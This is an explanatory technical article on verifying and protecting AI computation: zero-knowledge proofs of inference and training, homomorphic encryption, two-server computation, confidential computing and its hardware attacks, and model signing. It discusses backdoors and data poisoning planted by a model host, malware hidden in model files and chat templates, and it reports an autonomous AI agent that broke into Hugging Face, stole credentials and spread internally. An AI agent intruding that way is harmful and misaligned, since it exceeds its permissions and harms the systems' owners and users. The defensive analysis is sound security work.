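Cryptographers call such a file a zk-SNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the calculation. It is an "argument" because it is secure only against efficient provers, and "of knowledge" because the prover must know values that satisfy the equations. It is "zero-knowledge" if a simulator that doesn't know the secret values could produce files that no efficient observer could tell apart from real proofs. The bank therefore learns nothing about the weights or data except that the claim is true.

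### The cost of proving an answer

Proofs are easy to check but slow to produce. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is partly because models normally compute with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, not just the answer.

A 2024 system called zkLLM first brought such proofs to models with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model of this size and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of the network over a text). With current methods, Snoogle needs to commit to the weights only once, because they don't change between tokens, and it doesn't need a separate proof for every token. A 2,000-token answer would therefore take less time than the estimate *DiFR* repeats, which is about 23 days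 for commitments and 18 days for proofs.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole answer at once. A language model writes one token at a time, but once the answer exists, a single pass over the full text shows what the model would have predicted at each position. The table compares DeepProve with zkLLM and Attestable, another system from 2026.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Checking time |
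|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass | under 200 kB | just under 4 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute | 13 to 18 MB | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |

Xia and colleagues measured the proof sizes by running DeepProve themselves. The system reached 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and up to 1,855 when it spread the work over several machines. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had needed 21.8 seconds for a single pass of GPT-2, which was already 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems.

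Attestable is far faster than the others and would be fast enough for some commercial uses. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company has not named its proof system or published an analysis of its soundness. Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard it would be to forge a proof.

Clients who can accept weaker guarantees can use checks that need less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the server commit to the output of every neuron in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks its value against the weights and the values that fed into it. It then does the same for a random neuron among those that supplied these values, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated neurons worked badly because a substituted model often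 differs noticeably only in its late layers.

This method takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But it reveals some of the model's internal values, and its security argument covers only a server that swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently. Three obvious ways of forging the values failed in experiments, but cleverer ones might succeed.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead gives full proofs for a random selection of layers, and its experiments include one on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights. If a server cheats in one of 80 layers and the client checks eight at random, the client has a 10 per cent chance of catching it on each query. A server that cheats on every query therefore has a 99 per cent chance of being caught within 44 queries, but one that cheats only once would probably go undetected.

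### The cost of proving training

Training is much harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and has steps that each depend on the ones before. A prover has to cover every step's forward pass, gradient calculation and weight update.

Kaizen, a system from 2024, produced proofs of training for an image classifier with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Kaizen's time as 882 seconds per step. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 images in batches of 16 would take about 32 days. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) was much faster on a recurrent network that processes text one character at a time.

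Other systems cover only fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a finished model to a new task. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
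| SUMMER, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds | 165 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | LoRA matrices, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | 4.1 MB for a whole run | 0.18 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | LoRA matrices for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |

The third row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Each VeriLoRA step used a single training example, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one graphics processor. Snoogle could save the weights after each step and prove many steps in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

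Liao and colleagues reported that the proof takes roughly 1,000 times the resources of an ordinary training step. Xia and colleagues, who share an author with them, measured a ratio of between 5,000 and 11,100 for the model with 7 billion weights. The proving times are similar, but the times for an ordinary step differ. Liao and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds, while the ratio in the later paper implies about 0.02 seconds. Xia and colleagues also found that checking the proof took 12 to 40 seconds, rather than 2.

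These systems are still very far from proving how a large language model was originally trained. Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 2 trillion tokens would take about 10,000 years on one processor. Original training also updates all the weights, while this fine-tuning step updated only small added matrices.

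### What a valid proof leaves open

Snoogle could add 500 invented loans to the data, all showing that applicants from one street repaid in full, then commit to the data, train honestly and produce a valid proof. As Alam and Saalmann explain, cryptographic protocols force a malicious party to follow the rules but still let it choose its own inputs, so they cannot prevent data poisoning. The commitment does make later investigation easier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which auditors can choose a function after training and ask for a proof of its value on the committed data and weights. The bank could ask how many loans came from each street, but it would have to know what to look for.

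The value of a proof also depends on whether the specification is correct. If the training program contains a mistake, Snoogle can still prove that it ran that program. The equations can be wrong too. In the refactored release of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the values of the weights to the claim, so a run with altered weights still passed. A host could have used this gap to substitute another model.

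If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise as well as its computers, it relies on Snoogle to choose the network, the features and the settings, usually after many trial runs. A proof of the final run doesn't show why Snoogle made those choices, and Snoogle can search through settings for a bias that benefits it, just as it could search through seeds. If the bank knew enough to write the whole specification, it could rent computers and do the training itself.

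HTTPS proves to a browser which server it is connected to, but doesn't restrict what that server sends. A proof of training shows that a calculation followed its specification, no matter who delivers the file, but it doesn't identify the company that produced the proof. The bank would therefore also want Snoogle's digital signature on the commitments, so that it could hold Snoogle responsible if the data turned out to be false.

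### Checking the result instead of the method

A client that cannot judge the method can ask for a proof about the finished model. For some simple models, Snoogle can prove that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. Tan and colleagues consider training that minimises a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function with no false bottoms, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights. If w* is the optimum and ∇L(w) is the gradient at Snoogle's weights w, then

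‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ.

For example, if λ is 0.25 and the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are within 0.004 of the optimum. Snoogle only has to prove the gradient's length, so the work required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the company gains nothing from trying many seeds. The researchers tested this on logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard kinds of simple classifier, but an ordinary deep network has no single optimum to compare its weights with.

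For larger models, Liang and colleagues prove how well the model scores on a test. Snoogle commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to the test. It then proves the committed model's score on those texts. By adding up the times for the separate operations, they estimated that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that checking would take under half a second. But a test score cannot reveal a backdoor that almost no ordinary input triggers.

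The bank also can't tell from a good score whether a better classifier was available. Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff addressed this in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021) with PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. The client has a small number of labelled examples and talks to an untrusted prover. Except with a small probability, the client must either end up with a model whose error is close to the lowest in some agreed class or reject.

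Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "approve if income is at least t". Snoogle proposes t = 30,000 and claims that 4 per cent of applicants earn less than this and would repay, while another 4 per cent earn at least this much and would default. Its rule is wrong about both groups, so its error is 8 per cent. A rule with a higher t also rejects the whole first group, and one with a lower t also approves the whole second group. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 4 per cent, and Snoogle's is at most twice the best. The bank only has to check the two percentages on its own examples.

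The 2021 paper extends this idea to rules with d thresholds. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, while checking one takes only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000, checking takes on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000. However, the paper also constructs a class of rules for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. The guarantee concerns average error, as a test score does, so it can miss a backdoor that is rarely triggered.

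In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum train a model to prove to a fixed checking program that its individual answers are correct. In one experiment, a small transformer computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 91 and 35, the answer is 7, and the model can prove it by supplying 2 and −5. The checker confirms that 7 divides both numbers and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. This equation means that any common divisor of 91 and 35 must also divide 7, so none can be larger.

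No model can prove a wrong answer, however Snoogle trained it, so a backdoor could not make the client accept one. The model may still sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, and a backdoor could cause such failures. The method requires a checker that can recognise correct answers. Such checkers exist for many mathematical problems, but none can confirm, when a customer applies for a loan, that the customer will repay it.

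## Computing on data that stays encrypted

A proof can show the bank that Snoogle ran the right classifier on an application, but Snoogle still has to read the application to run the classifier. HTTPS protects the data only until Snoogle's server decrypts them. The same is true of a prompt sent to a hosted chatbot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that the prompt, the answer and the model's weights all sit unencrypted in the server's memory during an ordinary run. Anyone who controls the operating system or has physical access to the machine can read them.

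There are three main ways to protect data during computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts that it cannot decrypt. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several parties so that no single party can read them. Confidential computing decrypts the data, but only inside an area of a chip that is meant to be inaccessible to the server's owner.

### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

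Most recent work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme that computes with approximate decimal numbers and hides them with small random errors, as in learning with errors (LWE). The miniature version below uses single whole numbers, while CKKS typically uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients.

All calculations are modulo Q = 100,000,000, and the client's secret key is s = 5. To encrypt a number m, the client multiplies it by 1,000, adds a small error e, picks a random a and computes

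b = −as + 1,000m + e mod Q.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The client decrypts it by computing b + as modulo Q and dividing by 1,000.

| Ciphertext | a | b | b + 5a mod Q | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 3, with error 2 | 38,120,457 | 9,400,717 | 3,002 | 3.002 |
| Encryption of 4, with error −1 | 74,011,823 | 29,944,884 | 3,999 | 3.999 |
| Sum of the two pairs | 12,132,280 | 39,345,601 | 7,001 | 7.001 |

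The server produced the last row by adding the pairs entry by entry, which doesn't require s. To multiply the two numbers, it uses the identity

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The server can calculate b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ itself. To turn these three numbers back into a pair, it uses an evaluation key supplied by the client, which is essentially an encryption of s². The pair decrypts to about 3,002 × 3,999 = 12,004,998. This represents 12.005, because each factor had a scale of 1,000 and the product therefore has a scale of 1,000,000. The server restores the original scale by dividing the ciphertext and the modulus by 1,000, so the result decrypts to about 12,005 modulo 100,000.

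The multiplication has increased the error from at most 0.002 to 0.005 and used up most of the modulus. Multiplying the result by an encryption of 2 would give about 24 million, which exceeds 100,000, so the answer would wrap around and become meaningless. Real systems start with a modulus several hundred digits long, but each successive multiplication still shortens it.

When the modulus runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, a technique Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a fresh ciphertext of the same message. This removes the accumulated noise in schemes for exact numbers, while in CKKS it restores the modulus but adds a little more error.

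Bootstrapping is slow. In Kanpak and Unat's *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), one bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. This is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, and it allows 13 more multiplications in a row. Bootstrapping also requires assuming that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself.

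The client must not send exact decrypted values back to the server. If the server learned that the sum in the table decrypts to 7,001, it would have an equation for s with no unknown error. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their client never returns a decryption result.

### Why softmax is expensive

The weighted sums in a neural network need only addition and multiplication. Softmax, which a transformer uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier token, needs more. It turns scores x₁, x₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

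softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

CKKS has no exponential and no division, so the server has to approximate both with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is within 0.003 of exp(x) when x is between −½ and ½. At x = −10 it gives about −126, while the true value is almost zero. A wider range of inputs needs a higher-degree polynomial, which requires more multiplications and bootstraps.

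Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, keep the range small by using the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

Suppose the scores are 2 and 0. The server first halves them to 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their total gives 0.881 and 0.119, which is the softmax of 2 and 0. Larger scores need more rounds, and each round needs another polynomial to do the division.

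Ordinary software also subtracts the largest score from all the others before it starts, but a server can't identify the largest score from ciphertexts alone. Fan and colleagues instead use sample texts to estimate an upper limit beforehand, and subtract that. They add a safety margin because the polynomials could fail if a prompt produced scores outside the expected range.

A few internal values in large language models are far bigger than the rest, and they widen the range of values that the encrypted computation must handle. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, shrink them by putting fixed extra tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates so that one large value becomes many moderate ones. CryptoNets, an early system from 2016 that classified encrypted images of handwritten digits, avoided the problem by using squaring as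 its only non-linear function, but someone who wants to run an existing language model can't do that.

Encrypted computation also takes a lot of memory. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Cerium* that a model with 8 billion weights would need 112 terabytes in encrypted form, but that their compression method reduces this by a factor of about 100.

### Splitting an input between two servers

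In secret sharing, the client splits each number into random shares that add up to it. Suppose two servers, run by different companies, evaluate the neuron ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) on the input (5, 2), with all calculations modulo 1,000. The client splits 5 into 731 and 274, which add up to 1,005, and 2 into 118 and 884. It sends the first share of each number to server A and the second to server B. Each share alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing about the input.

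If the weights are public, each server can calculate the weighted sum on its own shares:

- Server A computes 3 × 731 − 2 × 118 − 1, which is 956 modulo 1,000.
- Server B computes 3 × 274 − 2 × 884, which is 54 modulo 1,000.

The results add up to 1,010, or 10 modulo 1,000, which is the correct value of 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 − 1. The servers didn't have to exchange any messages, and neither of them knows the answer.

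Multiplying two secret numbers x and y does take communication. A method that Donald Beaver published in 1991 uses random numbers u and v and their product w, which the servers receive as shares in advance. The servers reveal x − u and y − v to each other, then calculate shares of the product from

xy = w + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v).

If x = 5, y = 2, u = 7 and v = 9, the right-hand side is 63 − 18 − 49 + 14 = 10. The differences reveal nothing about x and y as long as the servers use each u and v only once.

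Computing a ReLU requires comparing a number with zero. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) have the servers reveal the secret number plus a random mask. Using a technique called function secret sharing, each server applies its own key to the masked number and gets a share of the answer to a question such as "is the original number positive?". Again, every number needs a fresh mask, because subtracting two values with the same mask would reveal the difference between the originals. For exponentials and division, the same method lets the servers look up the right piece of a piecewise polynomial without learning which piece it is.

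Computing on data split into shares between two servers is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but it fails completely if the servers pool their shares. The proof for *FuseFSS* also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that a trusted party hands out the masks and keys.

### Adding up updates from many clients

Training can use a simpler protocol because the server often needs only a total. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the weight changes to a server, which averages them. Individual changes can reveal a lot about the data behind them. Secure aggregation hides each client's changes from the server and reveals only the sum.

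Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9 and calculate modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one member adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second clients agree on 62, the first and third on 81, and the second and third on 35.

| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 62 + 81 | 48 |
| Second | 7 − 62 + 35 | 80 |
| Third | 9 − 81 − 35 | 93 |

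The three numbers add up to 221, so the server gets 21 modulo 100. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel, and the server learns only the sum of the three values modulo 100.

Real updates contain millions of numbers. Each pair of clients can use the key agreement from TLS to establish a short shared secret, then expand it into millions of masks with a pseudorandom generator. But if a client loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. Without the third client, the server would get 28 instead of 12. In a 2017 protocol by Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, clients secret-share their mask seeds in advance so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks.

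The sum itself can still reveal information about individual clients. If the first two clients tell the server their numbers, the server can subtract 5 and 7 from 21 to find the third. With thousands of honest clients, the sum reveals much less about any one of them.

### What private inference costs today

Encrypted inference has become much faster. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first multi-party system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, needed about five minutes per token. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest times for homomorphic encryption. The table compares recent systems. The "prompt" times cover one pass over the input, and generating an answer takes further passes.

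| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Park and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-2-7B, 4,096-token prompt, last 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds, then 33 per generated token |
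| Kanpak and Unat, homomorphic | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 per generated token |
| Ma and colleagues, two servers | GPT-2, 128-token prompt | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 1.07 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues, two servers | Llama-3.1-8B, 64-token prompt | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 10.6 seconds |

None of these rows includes a time for the same model unencrypted, but we can estimate one from the hardware. An ordinary run has to read every weight at least once. Eight billion weights of two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which an RTX PRO 6000 can read in about 10 milliseconds. You et al. needed 85.3 seconds on one such card, roughly 8,500 times as long. Ordinary runs take longer than this minimum, so encryption probably slows the model by several thousand times. By the same estimate, the two-server system is up to about 1,000 times slower than an unprotected model.

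Ma and colleagues measured one model with and without encryption. BERT, a small language model used mainly for classification, took 290 seconds to run on BumbleBee, an older two-party system, and 3.3 seconds unencrypted. Only the unencrypted run used a graphics processor, so encryption accounts for just part of the difference.

GPT-2 small has the slowest times in the table, even though it has only about 124 million weights. A 16-token answer would take more than three and a half hours. One reason is that Kanpak and Unat let the client go offline while the server generates the whole answer, so the server must choose each token without learning which one it chose. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, then multiplies this list by the table of token representations to get the next input.

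Most of that time goes on bootstrapping, which happens 1,072 times per generated token. In work by You and colleagues, a bootstrap takes only 19 milliseconds on the same type of processor, although with different settings. At that speed, generating a token would take under three minutes.

Park and colleagues save time by encrypting only the end of the prompt. This suits a client with a long public document and a short confidential question, but the server can read the rest of the prompt.

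Two-server systems instead send a lot of data over the network. For GPT-2, each server sends 0.78 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues measured their times with fast local connections and estimated the effect of real networks. BERT-base took 1.15 seconds in their measurements, and they estimated that it would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer-distance one. The Llama run also uses up 160 gigabytes of keys, which the servers must receive beforehand and can use only once.

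*CipherGenome* (2026) describes a compromise for a model that processes DNA sequences. The server does the matrix multiplications on lattice-encrypted data, and the client does the non-linear steps. Processing 1,024 tokens takes 6.85 seconds on two H100s and transfers 8.94 megabytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes in total. The client has to stay online throughout.

### Trusting a chip instead

Confidential computing avoids nearly all of this overhead. The server runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operating system and the server's owner never receive. The processor decrypts the data inside the chip, so the model runs at ordinary speed. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The protected area can also include a recent Nvidia graphics processor, where most of a model's computation takes place.

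The client needs evidence that it is talking to such a machine and not an imitation. It gets this through attestation:

1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware, which the manufacturer has certified.
3. The graphics processor produces a similar signed report about its own state.
4. The client checks both signatures and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
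5. It then sends its prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

A client can use an attestation to check what software a server is running, much as a browser uses a web certificate to check who controls the server. Both checks rely on a signature from an organisation the client has decided to trust.

Confidential computing is already in commercial use. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents virtual machines that combine H100s with Intel's TDX, and that Nvidia describes the H100's confidential mode as protecting data and applications while in use. Meta uses confidential computing in Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp.

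Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s processed 4 to 8 per cent less text in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on Nvidia's newer B200s in a well-configured system. One of their tests used a model with 229 billion weights, far larger than any model in the table of encrypted systems.

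Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance, mainly because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the graphics processor. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled the commands, protection raised it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

### Attacks on the hardware

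All this depends on the chip's secrets staying hidden, and researchers have repeatedly shown that they may not. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail defeated the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), an attacker who already controls the operating system places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack takes about three minutes. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can infer secrets from patterns in the ciphertexts.

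Those secrets include attestation keys, which the researchers extracted from fully updated Intel machines. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a machine is protected. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this also lets attackers run AI workloads on Nvidia hardware with no protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, a similar attack on machines with older memory, needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes.

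A later attack, DDRop, uses a device that costs less than $200 to silently discard some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old encrypted data as if they were current. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers gained full control of protected machines on Intel's TDX, and that no simple software patch can fix the flaw. TLS prevents the equivalent attack on network traffic by counting records, but these memory systems have no such check.

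Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. That is reasonable if the attacker is a remote hacker or another customer on the same machine. It helps the bank less, because Snoogle owns the servers and can open them at any time.

Other attacks, such as Fabricked, need no physical access. The host's firmware sets up how data is routed inside an AMD processor. In Fabricked, malicious firmware skips two steps that should lock this routing, then diverts the data that the processor needs to set up its table of memory permissions. The processor reports that protection is active even though the table is empty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host can then read protected memory and forge attestations, and the attack worked every time.

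AMD issued firmware updates, but in September 2026 the same research project published *Mior*, which corrupts the routing differently, to much the same effect. StackWarp, from January 2026, lets a host take over a protected AMD machine by shifting a pointer the machine uses to track its work. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the attack can recover a private signing key from a single faulty signature. AMD has released patches for that flaw too.

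Sound hardware doesn't protect a client's data if the data go to the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied the protocol that combines attestation with TLS and showed that a client can check a genuine protected server, then unknowingly encrypt its data for a compromised one. The attestation proves what software is running but not on which machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems.

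### Choosing between them

The case for homomorphic encryption is strongest when the host itself is the adversary, because someone with access to the server sees only ciphertexts. Confidentiality depends on the client keeping its key safe and on the hardness of certain structured lattice problems. As Jayashankar and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on the hardware, the host's software or two companies not colluding.

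The slowdown matters less for small models. You et al. ran BERT-Base under encryption in 15 seconds on one H100, and a loan classifier can be far smaller than BERT. A bank that takes a day to decide on a loan could easily wait that long. Few people would wait half a minute for each word of a chatbot's answer, so for large language models the realistic choice at present is usually between confidential computing and no protection from the host.

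Confidential computing still makes spying harder. An employee with administrator rights, who could otherwise read the prompts directly, needs an unpatched flaw or a device inside the server. But a flaw in one manufacturer's chips can expose every customer who relies on them, and a client cannot tell when someone has stolen an attestation key. Confidential computing is therefore poorly suited to data that must stay secret for decades.

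Two-server computation is between the other two approaches in speed. It makes most sense where independent organisations already have reasons not to collude, such as competing banks that want to assess a borrower together.

### Private answers can still be wrong

None of these methods makes an untrustworthy model trustworthy. Homomorphic encryption doesn't even guarantee that the server ran the right model. If Snoogle adds 1,000 to b in the encrypted sum from the first table, the result decrypts to 8.001 instead of 7.001, and the client sees nothing unusual. TLS would reject a record with a single altered bit, but a homomorphic scheme has to let the server alter ciphertexts to compute on them. In the two-server example, a dishonest server could add 1 to its share and change the answer by 1. A client who wants correct answers as well as private ones also needs a safeguard such as a zero-knowledge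 proof, which requires more computation.

A backdoor works just as well on encrypted data. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so Snoogle's rigged classifier can do it on an encrypted application and return an encrypted "approve". Snoogle would not know which customer had used the backdoor, but that customer would already have paid for it.

Encryption can also interfere with defences. A host that cannot read its inputs cannot screen them for known triggers or dangerous requests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make abuse harder to monitor, and suggest limiting the number of queries and checking outputs at points where the system reveals them anyway. Secure aggregation causes a similar problem. If the third client sends 60 instead of 9, the server sees a total of 72 and cannot tell whether any client distorted it, or which one.

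Attestation gives the bank some assurance about integrity as well as privacy. If the signed hash covers the classifier's weights, and the hardware is sound, the bank knows that Snoogle ran the agreed file and did not substitute one that was cheaper to run. Attestation slows the computation by a few per cent, far less than a cryptographic proof would. But if the agreed file already contains the backdoor, the hash will match and the customer with the signed application will still get the loan.

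## Signing models and media the way software is signed

If the bank downloads Snoogle's classifier and runs it on its own computers, it needs to know that the file it loads is the one Snoogle published. Software companies have had this problem for decades, and they deal with it by code signing, attaching a digital signature to each program they release. Since 2025, some companies have signed models in much the same way.

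### What can go wrong between publisher and user

Most open models reach their users through model hubs, public sites where anyone can open an account and upload files. Hugging Face is the largest. The security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories there in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

An intruder who took over a hub could replace a model's weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's production systems in July, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the agent had altered any public model. If it had, HTTPS would not have helped, because the hub itself would have sent the altered file, and the intruder could also have replaced any hash displayed beside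 it. A user who recorded the hash earlier can tell that the file has changed since then, but Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that the recorded hash doesn't show whether it was ever the right file.

Attackers can also set up a lookalike repository without breaking into an existing one. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the copy included a loading script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that someone probably inflated the count.

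Some model files are programs. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file runs them, whatever they are. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was disguised as a language model but contained no weights. Loading it gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Users had downloaded it 108 times, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

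A newer format, Safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it cannot run code. But a model usually needs other files or settings. Two of the models that malspark found had malware attached after the weights, where ordinary software never reads it. On 26 November the attacker updated the models' chat template, the script that formats each prompt, so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the malware.

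### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for model signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with several kinds of key, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Suppose Snoogle's classifier consists of a weights file, a script that prepares applications and a settings file with the score needed for approval. Publishing it would work as follows:

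1. Snoogle hashes each of the three files.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It proves its identity to Sigstore, for example by logging in to a company email account. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new public key. Snoogle signs the manifest with the matching private key, then throws that key away.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
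5. Before loading anything, the bank hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and the proof that the log contains the entry.

The manifest has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. If Snoogle signed only the weights, an attacker could lower the approval score in the settings file and the signature would still be valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack like this that tampers with unsigned templates, and notes that signing and checking the whole bundle prevents it.

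The log is a Merkle tree, so a short list of hashes proves that it contains a particular entry. The log also shows that Snoogle signed while the certificate was valid, a period of about ten minutes, so the bank can still check the signature years later.

In step 5, the bank must already know which identity to expect. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter correctly under its own name, and the signature would have passed every mathematical check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore has users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature.

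### Lessons from stolen keys and wrongly issued certificates

Model signing borrows from both web certificates and code signing, and most of its unusual features are responses to failures in those systems.

| | Web certificates | Code signing | Models signed with Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | A web address and a public key | A program | A list of file hashes |
| Life of the signer's or site's certificate | At most 200 days | Up to about 15 months | About ten minutes |
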